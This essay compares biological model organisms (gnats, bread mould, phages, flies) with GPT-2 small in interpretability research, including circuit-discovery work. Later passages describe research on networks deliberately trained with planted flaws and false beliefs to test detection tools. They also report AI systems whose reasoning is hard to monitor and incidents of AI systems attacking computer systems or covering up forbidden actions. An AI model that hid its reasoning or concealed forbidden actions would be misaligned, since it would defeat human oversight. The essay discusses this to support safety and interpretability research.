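The fungus gnat *Sciara coprophila*, now classified as *Bradysia*, has even stranger chromosomes than the evening primrose. An embryo starts with three X chromosomes, two from its father and one from its mother. Most of its cells then discard one of the father's copies if the embryo will be female, or both if it will be male, so something must distinguish the father's chromosomes from the mother's. In 1960 Helen Crouse traced this difference, which she called imprinting, to one part of the X chromosome. Biologists did not find imprinting in mice until the 1980s.

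The gnat's main weakness was a shortage of mutants. Harris, Gardner and Oetting (1996), in *A Review of the Scientific Literature on Fungus Gnats*, report that X-rays produced ten times as many mutants in the fruit fly as in the gnat. The fly also had a higher natural mutation rate and a life cycle less than half as long. In 1960 gnat geneticists had only five marker mutants, two of them on the X chromosome, whereas Sturtevant had mapped six genes on the fly's X chromosome by 1913.

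In other ways the gnat was more convenient. Brown University's *Why Study Sciara?* reports that a laboratory can store the larvae in the cold for months with almost no care. It also describes two occasions when biologists considered the gnat as a major model organism but chose another species, first the fruit fly at a meeting in the 1930s and then Brenner's worm in the 1970s. The gnat probably had little chance either time, because fly geneticists already had twenty years of mutants by the 1930s and Brenner had proposed the worm in 1963.

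A few laboratories kept breeding the gnat, and new methods have made it more useful. *Development of Transformation for Genome Editing of an Emerging Model Organism* (Yamamoto and Gerbi, 2022) describes a way to insert DNA into its chromosomes. The gnat also has some chromosomes that persist only in the cells that give rise to sperm and eggs. They seemed to contain few genes, and in 1938 Charles Metz, who had worked out much of the gnat's genetics, suggested that they were disappearing. *Gene-rich germline-restricted chromosomes in black-winged fungus gnats evolved through hybridization* reported in 2022 that they contain many genes, which the gnats probably acquired long ago by interbreeding with another kind of gnat. This finding came from lines that laboratories had maintained since the 1920s.

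### The bread mould

The bread mould *Neurospora* had plenty of mutants. It carries one copy of each chromosome, as some yeast cells do, so a single mutation shows immediately. In 1941 Beadle and Tatum reported that they had irradiated its spores, grown them on rich food and then moved samples to a minimal diet. When a sample stopped growing, they added vitamins and other nutrients to find out what the mutant could no longer make. The results supported the idea that each gene controls one enzyme.

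The same test works in other microbes that can live on simple food. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Tatum used similar mutants to show that *E. coli* K-12 can exchange genes. Many geneticists who studied cell chemistry moved from the mould to bacteria, which can divide every 20 minutes, partly because the mould's best method was easy to use in other organisms.

The mould Neurospora still produced discoveries for the researchers who kept studying it. In 1973 geneticists described mutants of its daily clock, two years after Konopka and Benzer described such mutants in flies. In 1992 Nicoletta Romano and Giuseppe Macino reported that adding copies of a pigment gene could silence the mould's own copy. This silencing proved to be related to RNA interference, which biologists described in worms in 1998.

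### Viruses that infect bacteria

Max Delbrück, a physicist, came to Caltech in the 1930s intending to study flies, but he found phages simpler to work with. One infected *E. coli* cell can release about 100 new phages in 40 minutes. Phage experiments laid much of the groundwork for molecular biology between 1940 and 1970, and then many of the leading researchers left phage research.

In *The Phage Manifesto* (BEG News, 2003), the phage biologist Ry Young appealed for help. He wrote that US support had shrunk to a handful of grants, mostly to people late in their careers, and that the NIH was about to close the panel that reviewed most phage proposals. His account may be somewhat too bleak because he was campaigning for money, though a claim as specific as the panel's closure is hard to exaggerate.

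Biologists disagree about why phage research declined. Young's explanation fits best. He thought many prominent scientists had seen phages only as a means to an end, so they had little reason to stay once they thought they had reached it. *"French Phage Network" Annual Conference* blames a shift towards more complex organisms, as well as antibiotics, which made phages less interesting as medicines. But antibiotics cannot explain much of the decline in basic research, because its best decades were also the decades when antibiotics came into wide use. *Paving the Way to Unveil the Diversity and Evolution of Phage Genomes* suggests that researchers lacked sophisticated tools, but Benzer left for the fly and Brenner for the worm, whose genes were harder to study at the molecular level in the 1960s.

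Researchers left most phages unstudied. Young described the field's knowledge as "an inch wide and a mile deep", because it came mainly from a few phages of *E. coli*. Biologists learned only in the 1990s, for example, that the cholera bacterium gets its toxin from a phage.

Phage research revived quickly. In August 2004 more than 350 people from 24 countries attended what *2004 ASM Conference on the New Phage Biology* (2005) calls the first major international meeting in decades devoted only to phages. Sequencing had made phages much easier to compare, bacteria were becoming resistant to antibiotics, and ecologists had realised how common phages are in the sea. Many of the new researchers wanted to understand phages themselves instead of using them to study genes in general.

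Even the old phages still yield discoveries. *The Arms Race Between Bacteria and Their Viruses* (Brüssow, 2026) describes a recent experiment with T4, one of the phages that Delbrück's generation studied. One bacterial defence stops T6, a close relative of T4, but not T4 itself. The researchers infected cells with both phages so that they would exchange genes, then grew the offspring in bacteria that had this defence against T6 and a CRISPR system against T4. The survivors were T6 phages that had picked up a small T4 gene, *vs.3*, whose protein soaks up the molecule that bacteria use to trigger the defence. Geneticists crossed phages in much the same way in the 1940s, but they did not know about this defence and did not have CRISPR.

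### Mutants that make more work

In *Lords of the Fly*, Kohler (1994) compares the fruit fly to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. To map one mutant, Morgan's group had to breed and examine thousands of flies, and new mutants turned up among them.

Some invented numbers show how much the mutation rate matters. Suppose it takes 20,000 flies to map a mutant, and one fly in 10,000 has a new visible mutation. Mapping one mutant will then turn up two more on average, so a laboratory that starts with one will have 32 to map after five rounds. If mutations are ten times rarer, as they might be in a gnat, mapping each mutant will turn up only 0.2 new ones on average, and the laboratory will soon run out of mutants to map.

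Kohler (1999) also uses this abundance to explain why fly laboratories shared. He argues that their customs arose spontaneously during the early mapping work, to take advantage of all the mutants and research problems. A laboratory with more mutants than it can study loses little by giving some away, and gains when others find uses for them.

The breeder reactor helps explain why the fly beat the gnat, but not why some organisms lasted and others didn't, since *Neurospora* and phages also supplied many mutants and still lost researchers. Fly geneticists found in the 1940s that they could have plenty of mutants and still lack a way to answer the next question. *Review of "Lords of the Fly" by Robert E. Kohler* (2008) makes a related criticism of Kohler's account of Dobzhansky, who used chromosomes to work out how wild flies were related. Kohler attributes the project's rapid growth mainly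 to laboratory practices, but the idea that reversed stretches of chromosome could reveal family trees seems to have been just as important.

The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger (2015) puts more weight on surprise. He focuses on what he calls an experimental system, the whole working arrangement of materials, instruments and techniques. It has to be stable enough to repeat, but loose enough that small changes can produce something nobody was looking for. In Karl Popper's account of science, by contrast, a theorist asks a definite question and an experimenter tries to answer only that question.

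His main example is the study of how cells make proteins. In the late 1940s Paul Zamecnik's group in Boston began with an interest in cancer and ended up making protein in a test tube with the contents of broken rat liver cells. In the 1950s the group found amino acids attached to a small RNA, now called transfer RNA, which Zamecnik could not have set out to find because he did not know it existed. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used a similar system made from *E. coli* to read the first "word" of the genetic code.

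This is a good description of many discoveries in flies and bacteria, including the repeats that Ishino found beside *iap*. It is less helpful for predicting which organism will last, because the evening primrose and the gnat also produced many surprises, but biologists had no good way to follow them up. Metz could see chromosomes vanish from a gnat embryo, but he had too few mutants to find out which genes were involved.

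### New tools, new questions and other species

New tools revived interest in phages and gnats, but the tools explain when an organism became useful again better than why biologists chose it over others. Anyone can sequence the DNA of any species, for example. A tool favours one organism only if it works better in that organism or if somebody has already adapted it for use there.

The range of questions researchers can study in an organism seems to matter more. A phage has no embryo or nervous system, so Benzer had to change organisms when he became interested in behaviour. Fly researchers could move from chromosomes to embryos to brains and keep their stocks. Yeast may have lasted for the same reason, since it shares much of its cell machinery with humans, but *Neurospora* shares much of it too and never became as popular.

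Comparison with other species can also explain features of an organism that its specialists could not explain by studying it alone. Biologists needed other microbes to explain the CRISPR repeats in *E. coli*, and they needed T6 to find out what *vs.3* does in T4. Such comparisons work best when one of the species is already well known, so biologists have a reason to maintain the old organisms even if they want to study new ones.

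### Stocks, databases and their funding

The fly's shared collections are very large. Bilder and Irvine report in *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* (2017) that the stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, held 59,000 fly stocks and sent out 217,000 samples in 2016. It had users in 3,300 laboratories in 66 countries, and some paid as little as $4 a stock. Researchers gave it 2,600 new stocks that year. FlyBase, the online fly database, received more than 1.2 million page views a month, and its curators had to keep up with over 2,400 new fly papers a year.

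Stock centres make it cheap to start a project and possible to return to an old one, but they do not guarantee that an organism will be popular. The gnat has one too, at Brown University. A centre that depends on user fees is also vulnerable if its users leave. Fees covered 75% of the Bloomington centre's costs, and Bilder and Irvine note that centres with fewer users, such as those for other *Drosophila* species, had more trouble staying open. In 2017 nobody could freeze flies reliably enough to store a collection that way, so every stock had to be kept alive and breeding. A centre that closed for a few months could lose strains that had taken decades to collect.

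Model organism databases are vulnerable to funding cuts. In 2016 the NIH proposed merging several of them and cutting their budgets, but reconsidered after more than 10,000 people signed a protest letter. Bilder and Irvine warned that 91% of FlyBase's public funding still came from a single NIH institute.

FlyBase lost its grant in May 2025 because the NIH ended all grants to Harvard University. The grant was worth nearly $2 million, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*, and FlyBase had received federal money for more than 30 years. FlyBase said its teams at Indiana University and the University of Cambridge also lost their shares. The cut was aimed at Harvard, so it is not evidence about whether fly research was still productive.

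In March 2026 the NIH restored the money for the American teams but not for the Cambridge team, which curates new papers. FlyBase (2026) asked fly laboratories to contribute every year and warned that otherwise the database would be "frozen in its current state" and gradually become less useful. At 2,400 papers a year, a five-year gap in curation would leave out about 12,000. It would also harm other resources, such as Virtual Fly Brain, many of whose features depend on FlyBase's work (Virtual Fly Brain, *FlyBase Funding*, 2026).

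### People, money and the cost of switching

The famous organisms may have yielded more discoveries because more people studied them. To show that the fly is a better model organism than the gnat, a study would have to compare discoveries per unit of effort, and none of the histories above does this.

In a rough comparison, Yang and Du (2025) report in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds* that about 13% of Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, an elite group of biologists, work on yeast, worms or flies. Only about 4% of US papers that mention genes or cells name one of these organisms. But the institute favours basic research and many of the papers are medical, so the gap may reflect the kind of work more than its quality.

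Accumulated tools also make it hard for researchers to change organisms. In 2017 fly researchers had about 15,000 lines that carry GAL4 or a similar switch, and UAS lines for more than 4,500 genes. A biologist who chooses a new insect has to start with almost no such tools. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* repeats a description of model organisms as "comfort zones" that discourage difficult or disruptive questions. Farris's finding that US laboratories abandoned other insects for the fruit fly fits this account.

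People and money explain why an organism stays popular better than they explain how it became popular. Evening primroses were already a favourite when Morgan's small group took up flies. Phage research had prominent scientists and many grants in the 1960s, but later lost both. Its subsequent revival suggests that the lean years were due more to a shortage of researchers than to a lack of things left to discover.

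Use of today's popular organisms could decline too. Yang and Du calculate that the shares of the NIH's main research grants going to work on yeast, worms and flies have each fallen 44% to 69% from their highest levels since 2000. Measuring from the best year makes the falls look larger. Yang and Du also searched for the organisms' names in titles and abstracts, a method the NIH has criticised, but the drops are large even with these caveats.

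The comparison with organisms that fell out of use is also biased, because the four discussed here were important enough for people to write their histories. Species that one laboratory tried for a few years and gave up left few records, and some may have failed for quite different reasons.

### Organisms that changed in the laboratory

Biologists kept altering the organisms that lasted. Kohler describes the standard fly as an artificial animal that Morgan's group created by inbreeding. Later researchers added genes from yeast, jellyfish and mammals. Yeast geneticists have deleted almost every yeast gene in turn and rebuilt whole chromosomes. Much of what biologists learned came from comparing these altered versions with the standard strain, so a century of discoveries from "the fly" came from tens of thousands of variants. Researchers could do something similar with a frozen AI model by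 altering copies of it and keeping the original for comparison.

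## GPT-2 small: seven years of research on one frozen network

OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 small in 2019. The model is tiny and writes badly by the standards of 2026, but anyone can download it, its weights have not changed, and researchers still publish papers about it and experiment on altered copies. It is the nearest thing AI has to a model organism, especially in interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour.

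### How the network works

GPT-2 small predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely that token is to come next. The scores depend on the text and on the network's roughly 124 million weights.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP, a block that works on each token separately. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs in total. Each head or MLP can use whatever the earlier ones added, which makes about 32,000 connections, according to Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*.

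A circuit is a set of these components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. To find one, researchers disable a component and see what the network can no longer do, roughly as yeast geneticists do by deleting genes. Unlike a biologist studying a cell, they can also undo the change at once and record every number in the network as it runs.

### A circuit for one kind of sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small gets this right. The network scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 similar sentences. The average gap between the scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (*e*^3.56).

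Wang and colleagues started from the prediction and worked backwards. To find the heads that affected it directly, they ran the network on a sentence, replaced one head's output with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the gap shrank. They then looked for the heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads of seven kinds.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
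|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Induction | Use that record to detect the repeated name by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction |
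| Negative name mover | Lower the score of "Mary", perhaps to prevent overconfidence |
| Backup name mover | Take over if the name movers stop working |

When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads had unexpectedly taken over. Yeast geneticists have the same difficulty with genes that compensate for each other's loss.

When Wang and colleagues kept only the circuit and replaced the output of every other head with an average, the gap was still 87% of its normal size. They also tested whether the circuit contained every head that mattered. If it did, disabling some of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole network equally. This held for heads chosen at random or by kind. But when they searched for exceptions, they found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the network's entire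 gap.

So the circuit left out something important. The researchers had also concentrated on heads and largely set the MLPs aside. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these later MLPs together destroyed the ability. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads draw on the particular tokens they do.

Understanding the circuit did lead to a useful prediction. The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. They compared their work to research on model organisms and hoped that a detailed account of one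 task in one network would reveal things that occur more widely.

### Smaller parts than heads

A head may be too large to study as a single unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. From 2023 many researchers tried to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. They hope that each pattern, or "feature", stands for one recognisable thing. In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small's attention layers and estimated that at least 90% of its heads have several unrelated roles.

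Researchers still use such features on the Mary-and-John task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and reports that it gets only 79.7% right. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% is much higher, probably because they compared only the two names, while the newer figure seems to require the right name to beat every other token. The network can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still predict "the".

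Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the heads and MLPs in a different way. A head's weights form tables of numbers, or matrices, and any matrix *M* is exactly equal to a sum of simpler ones:

*M* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, with a strength of *σ*. A head's matrices have about 64 such terms, or "directions". Ahmad and colleagues scaled each direction by a number between 0 and 1, then had a computer lower as many of these numbers as it could while keeping the network's predictions nearly the same.

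For the Mary-and-John task, they needed only about 9% of the directions. The reduced network was right 70% of the time, compared with 79% for the full one. In one of the name movers, they also found a direction that separates names from action words such as "gave", another that picks out names in general, and another that marks the first token of the text. "Name mover" therefore describes only part of what the head does.

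The method is less convincing on a task where the network completes "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. With about 5% of the directions, the reduced network matched the full network's answer only 33% of the time, although many years would be correct. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes.

### An altered strain

Before a head or MLP uses the running list of numbers, a step called layer normalization rescales it. The scaling depends on the whole list, so a researcher cannot calculate exactly how much one head contributed to the final scores. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this step from every version of GPT-2 and gave the networks some extra training to adjust. In the largest version, prediction error rose by 0.03, so the network gave the correct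 next token about 3% less probability on average.

Researchers can now calculate a component's direct effect exactly in these altered networks. But attribution patching, a quick way to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output, did not become significantly more accurate, so layer normalization was apparently not the main source of its errors. Experiments on the altered networks also confirmed that certain "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 are inactive without the normalization step.

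The extra training changed the weights, so these networks are like mutant strains. A researcher who finds a circuit in one of them still has to check whether the original has it.

### More tasks and faster searches

By 2026 researchers had published circuits in GPT-2 small for choosing pronouns, completing acronyms, comparing years, solving simple syllogisms and answering multiple-choice questions. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) added one for matching a verb to its subject, as in "Alice walks". On the simplest sentences, 12 of the network's 144 attention heads gave 65% accuracy, close to the full network's 70%. On the most complex, the circuit needed 125 heads to reach 80%, while the full network scored 100%.

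A circuit with 87% of the heads does little to simplify the network. With plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads was right 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full network and 50% for guessing between two verb forms. Africa is sceptical of drawing conclusions from these poor results because the search added heads one at a time and could have missed some that matter only in combination.

Finding circuits by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. Most programs start afresh for each task, but Khadka trained one that carries over what it has learned. It removes connections step by step, and training rewarded it for leaving few of them while keeping GPT-2 small's predictions almost unchanged. Khadka trained it on 12 tasks of three types, then applied it to seven new tasks without further training. Earlier researchers had identified 44 important components across six of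 the new tasks, and the program's circuits included 42 of them.

The seventh task was to name a country's capital, for which nobody had published a compact circuit. The program kept 753 connections and scored 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match to the full network. This is the closest the paper comes to a new finding, but it is only a list of connections, without an explanation of what any of them do. Searches that start from scratch also still find smaller circuits with less computation.

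### One mechanism or several

Researchers usually treat a circuit as the way the network performs a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by writing several versions of the same task. For the Mary-and-John task, they changed details such as the number of people. They found a circuit for each version, then tried it on another version's sentences. In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions:

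- in no pair did both circuits work on the other version
- in six pairs, one circuit did and the other did not
- in one pair, neither did.

On a simpler task, completing a repeated sequence, both circuits worked in all three pairs.

Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. They found one that performed well on both by combining parts of two mechanisms. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

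Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of taking different circuits for different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but they generally worked on one another's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to achieve at least 99% of their performance. The search seems to have picked different circuits from a large set that would all have worked.

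Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test GPT-2 small, but their result is a good reason not to infer separate mechanisms from different connections alone. Rai and colleagues have better evidence because they tested whether each circuit worked on the other version of the task. But only one pair in GPT-2 small failed in both directions, and when one circuit works on both versions, its mechanism may include the other's. The evidence that GPT-2 small has entirely separate mechanisms for this task is therefore thin. There is stronger evidence that a circuit found on one set of sentences can be an incomplete account of the task.

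### Findings, methods and corrections

The work since 2025 has taught researchers about GPT-2 small in different ways.

| Work | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues | A method: altered networks that are easier to analyse |
| Africa | A new finding, but a tentative one |
| Ahmad and colleagues | A finer method, and a correction to the idea that a head has one job |
| Khadka | A method, tested mostly on circuits that others had found |
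| Rai and colleagues | A correction to the idea that a task has one circuit |

Research on GPT-2 small has produced more methods and corrections than newly explained behaviours. The corrections are still discoveries about the network, just as finding that some *E. coli* proteins oscillate was a discovery about genes biologists already knew. But researchers with a new method have a good reason to try it on the Mary-and-John task, because they can check their results against earlier work, so they keep returning to the same few behaviours.

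No one seems to have counted discoveries about GPT-2 small per researcher or per paper, so it is unclear whether research on it is yielding diminishing returns. There is also no obvious fixed set of discoveries to complete, because the network has 144 attention heads but nobody has a list of everything it can do.

Some researchers now build AI agents to do interpretability and want to test whether an agent can find a circuit itself. Fame has made GPT-2 small less useful for this test, because an agent that gives the right answer may have remembered it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, including the kinds of head involved, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

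### The search for a better fruit fly

Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which network should be the *Drosophila melanogaster* of interpretability. They want it to be open, cheap and easy to use, and representative of many other systems. Its training data should be public, its training should be repeatable, and there should be several versions trained from different random starting points.

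GPT-2 small meets only some of these criteria. For example, OpenAI published the weights but not the training text, which limits what researchers can study. Bayat Makou and colleagues were able to sort tokens by how often they occurred in Pythia's training data because that data is public.

Sharkey and colleagues also warn that researchers who rely on a model organism could learn many facts about its structure that have little practical use, or develop methods that fail on the systems whose safety matters most. They recommend pursuing scientific and engineering goals at the same time.

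Interpretability researchers were slow to move to stronger models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers from an earlier survey of the field. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Better open models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that many researchers found large models too difficult and expensive to run. The figure covers all models below that score, not just GPT-2, and the sample is too old to show what researchers use now.

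### Networks with planted flaws

AI researchers also use "model organism" for a network they deliberately train to have a known flaw so they can test whether a tool detects it. Such a network is more like the mice with a mutant *SOD1* gene than the fruit fly. It shares the mice's weakness, because the artificial flaw may differ from those that arise naturally.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method matters. They made 61 networks from two small open models and gave each a harmless quirk, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They trained another 96 networks to imitate models with the quirks.

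How well four interpretability tools revealed a quirk varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in the imitators. Success on the usual test networks may therefore exaggerate how well the tools would detect a real flaw. (The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but got so little from them that they left them out of the main results.)

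Training can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a flaw often damages a network's other abilities. They reanalysed 19 of the networks from Szablewski and colleagues using the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words. It worked better on networks that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This suggests that a tool could do badly on a test network because the network is damaged, and do better on an ordinary one. It does not prove that the damage hid the flaws, since the 19 networks had only three different planted flaws among them and differed in other ways.

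Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that such a network still converses, reasons and answers questions like the model it came from.

### Keeping old models available

GPT-2 small's weights take up about half a gigabyte. Thousands of people can keep identical copies at almost no cost, whereas a fly stock dies if nobody feeds it. Large open models are just as easy to copy but much harder to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of specialised memory. They built a shared service that does part of the job of a stock centre by keeping large models loaded and letting researchers send in experiments.

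Most of the strongest models are closed. Outsiders can send them text and read the replies, but cannot see the weights or the internal activity. The company that runs a closed model can also withdraw it at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred papers had used it, and OpenAI agreed to keep it available to researchers.

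In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the kind of loss that would have ended work on the scurfy mouse, and it means an old model could be studied again with better tools. But the promise does not give outsiders access to the weights, so the preserved models could not support a research community like the one around GPT-2 small unless Anthropic chose to share them.

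### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some of the researchers with the best access to new models no longer aim mainly to explain a network fully. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, had helped find the Mary-and-John circuit.

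Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

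The other reasons are about urgency. Companies often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

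Brenner left *E. coli* because he thought the important problems were nearly solved. Anthropic's team has almost the opposite reason for its change. It is still far from a full explanation and must work on safety problems before it has one.

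## Do findings about a frozen AI model carry over to newer ones?

The human body, which biologists wanted to explain, hardly changed during the century that geneticists spent on flies and mice. Friedman found leptin 45 years after the first obese mouse was born, and people still had the same hormone. The systems that AI researchers want to explain mostly keep changing, so a group that spends five years explaining one network may end up with a correct account of something nobody uses any more.

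A frozen model does not change, so whatever researchers learn about GPT-2 small will stay true of GPT-2 small. But if they study it to understand newer models, the work is useful only to the extent that those models resemble it.

### How quickly researchers change models

In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through about 108,000 papers that cite them, separating papers that used a model to produce a result from those that only mentioned it. Use of a model typically rises, peaks and then falls. Models released in 2019 peaked after about 4 years, those from 2021 after 2.9 years and those from 2023 after 1.5 years. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak shrank by 23% with each release year, so this period would be about a third as long for a model released four years later.

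The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could show a peak only if the peak came early, which may exaggerate the trend. But the trend also held when Trišović set a minimum age for the models. These scientists used models as tools, for example to sort documents. Interpretability researchers can keep studying one model for much longer, as they have with GPT-2 small.

Even scientists who want to use new models have trouble keeping up. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures the gap between the date of each study and the release date of the newest model it names. The average gap grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Medical researchers did move to newer models, but more slowly than companies released them. If they had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023, the gap would have reached about 33 months.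 *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts papers published after a company had already retired the model they used.

Many papers generalize too far from the models they tested. Gringras (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the median paper tested models weaker than the best available, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A finding about an old model can still be sound, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that we can't tell from a model's age alone how durable a mechanism is. A claim that AI scores 60% on some exam may be out of date within months, while one about how attention heads copy names might hold for years if newer networks copy names the same way.

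### Reasons to expect a match

A fly gene often has a human counterpart because both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Most new language models inherit nothing from older ones in this sense, because developers start training them from random weights. The exception is a model that a company makes by training an existing one further, which is more like a mutant strain. Models trained from scratch may still resemble one another because developers use similar architectures and train them on much of the same text to predict the next token.

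This is closer to convergent evolution, in which species arrive at similar solutions independently. Plants and flies both keep time with a feedback loop, but plants build theirs largely from unrelated proteins. A biologist who knew only the fly's clock could have guessed that plants use a feedback loop too, but still been wrong about most of the proteins in it.

AI researchers draw much the same distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak universality" for the idea that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, and "strong universality" for the idea that they also represent information in the same way. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the weak version but consider the evidence for the strong one fragile. They warn that if only the weak version is true, even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to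 others.

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that all capable systems converge on a single best representation of the world. They propose that brains and neural networks resemble each other to the extent that they developed under similar constraints. If they are right, findings should carry over well between models with similar training, and less well each time developers change the training.

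### The same circuits in other models

The most encouraging evidence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models, each saved at 154 points during its training.

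Individual heads did not reliably keep their roles during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. Another head, which helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", faded late in training while a different head took over. But the steps of the Mary-and-John algorithm remained. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance depended on each step. The scores were generally above 50% in every model size they tested, and were above 70% for the heads that make the final choice between the names.

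The match with GPT-2 small was not perfect, since Pythia's counterparts of the negative name movers help the model by lowering the score of the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues also caution that their tasks were easy enough for small models, and that all the Pythia models share an architecture and training text.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested how much changes when only the random starting weights differ. Trott compared nine copies of Pythia in each of four sizes, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. In every size, these heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens, and their growth followed almost the same curve (average correlation 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between sizes), but they formed in different layers. Trott recorded what the heads attended to but did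 not test what they contributed to the model's predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that copies of a very small Pythia model differed in mechanism, and compared them to simple biological circuits that produce almost identical activity by different means.

Findings seem to carry over less well between model families. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied four tasks in three models from different families, each of which uses about a billion weights at a time. Xu sorted attention heads by what they attended to and disabled one kind at a time. On the Mary-and-John task, a different kind mattered most in each model.

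| Model | Heads whose loss did the most harm | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Previous token | 90% | about 8% |
| OLMo 1B | S-inhibition | 88% | about 56% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Name mover | 59% | about 41% |

Across all 12 combinations of task and model, no two had the same main kind of head with a similar effect.

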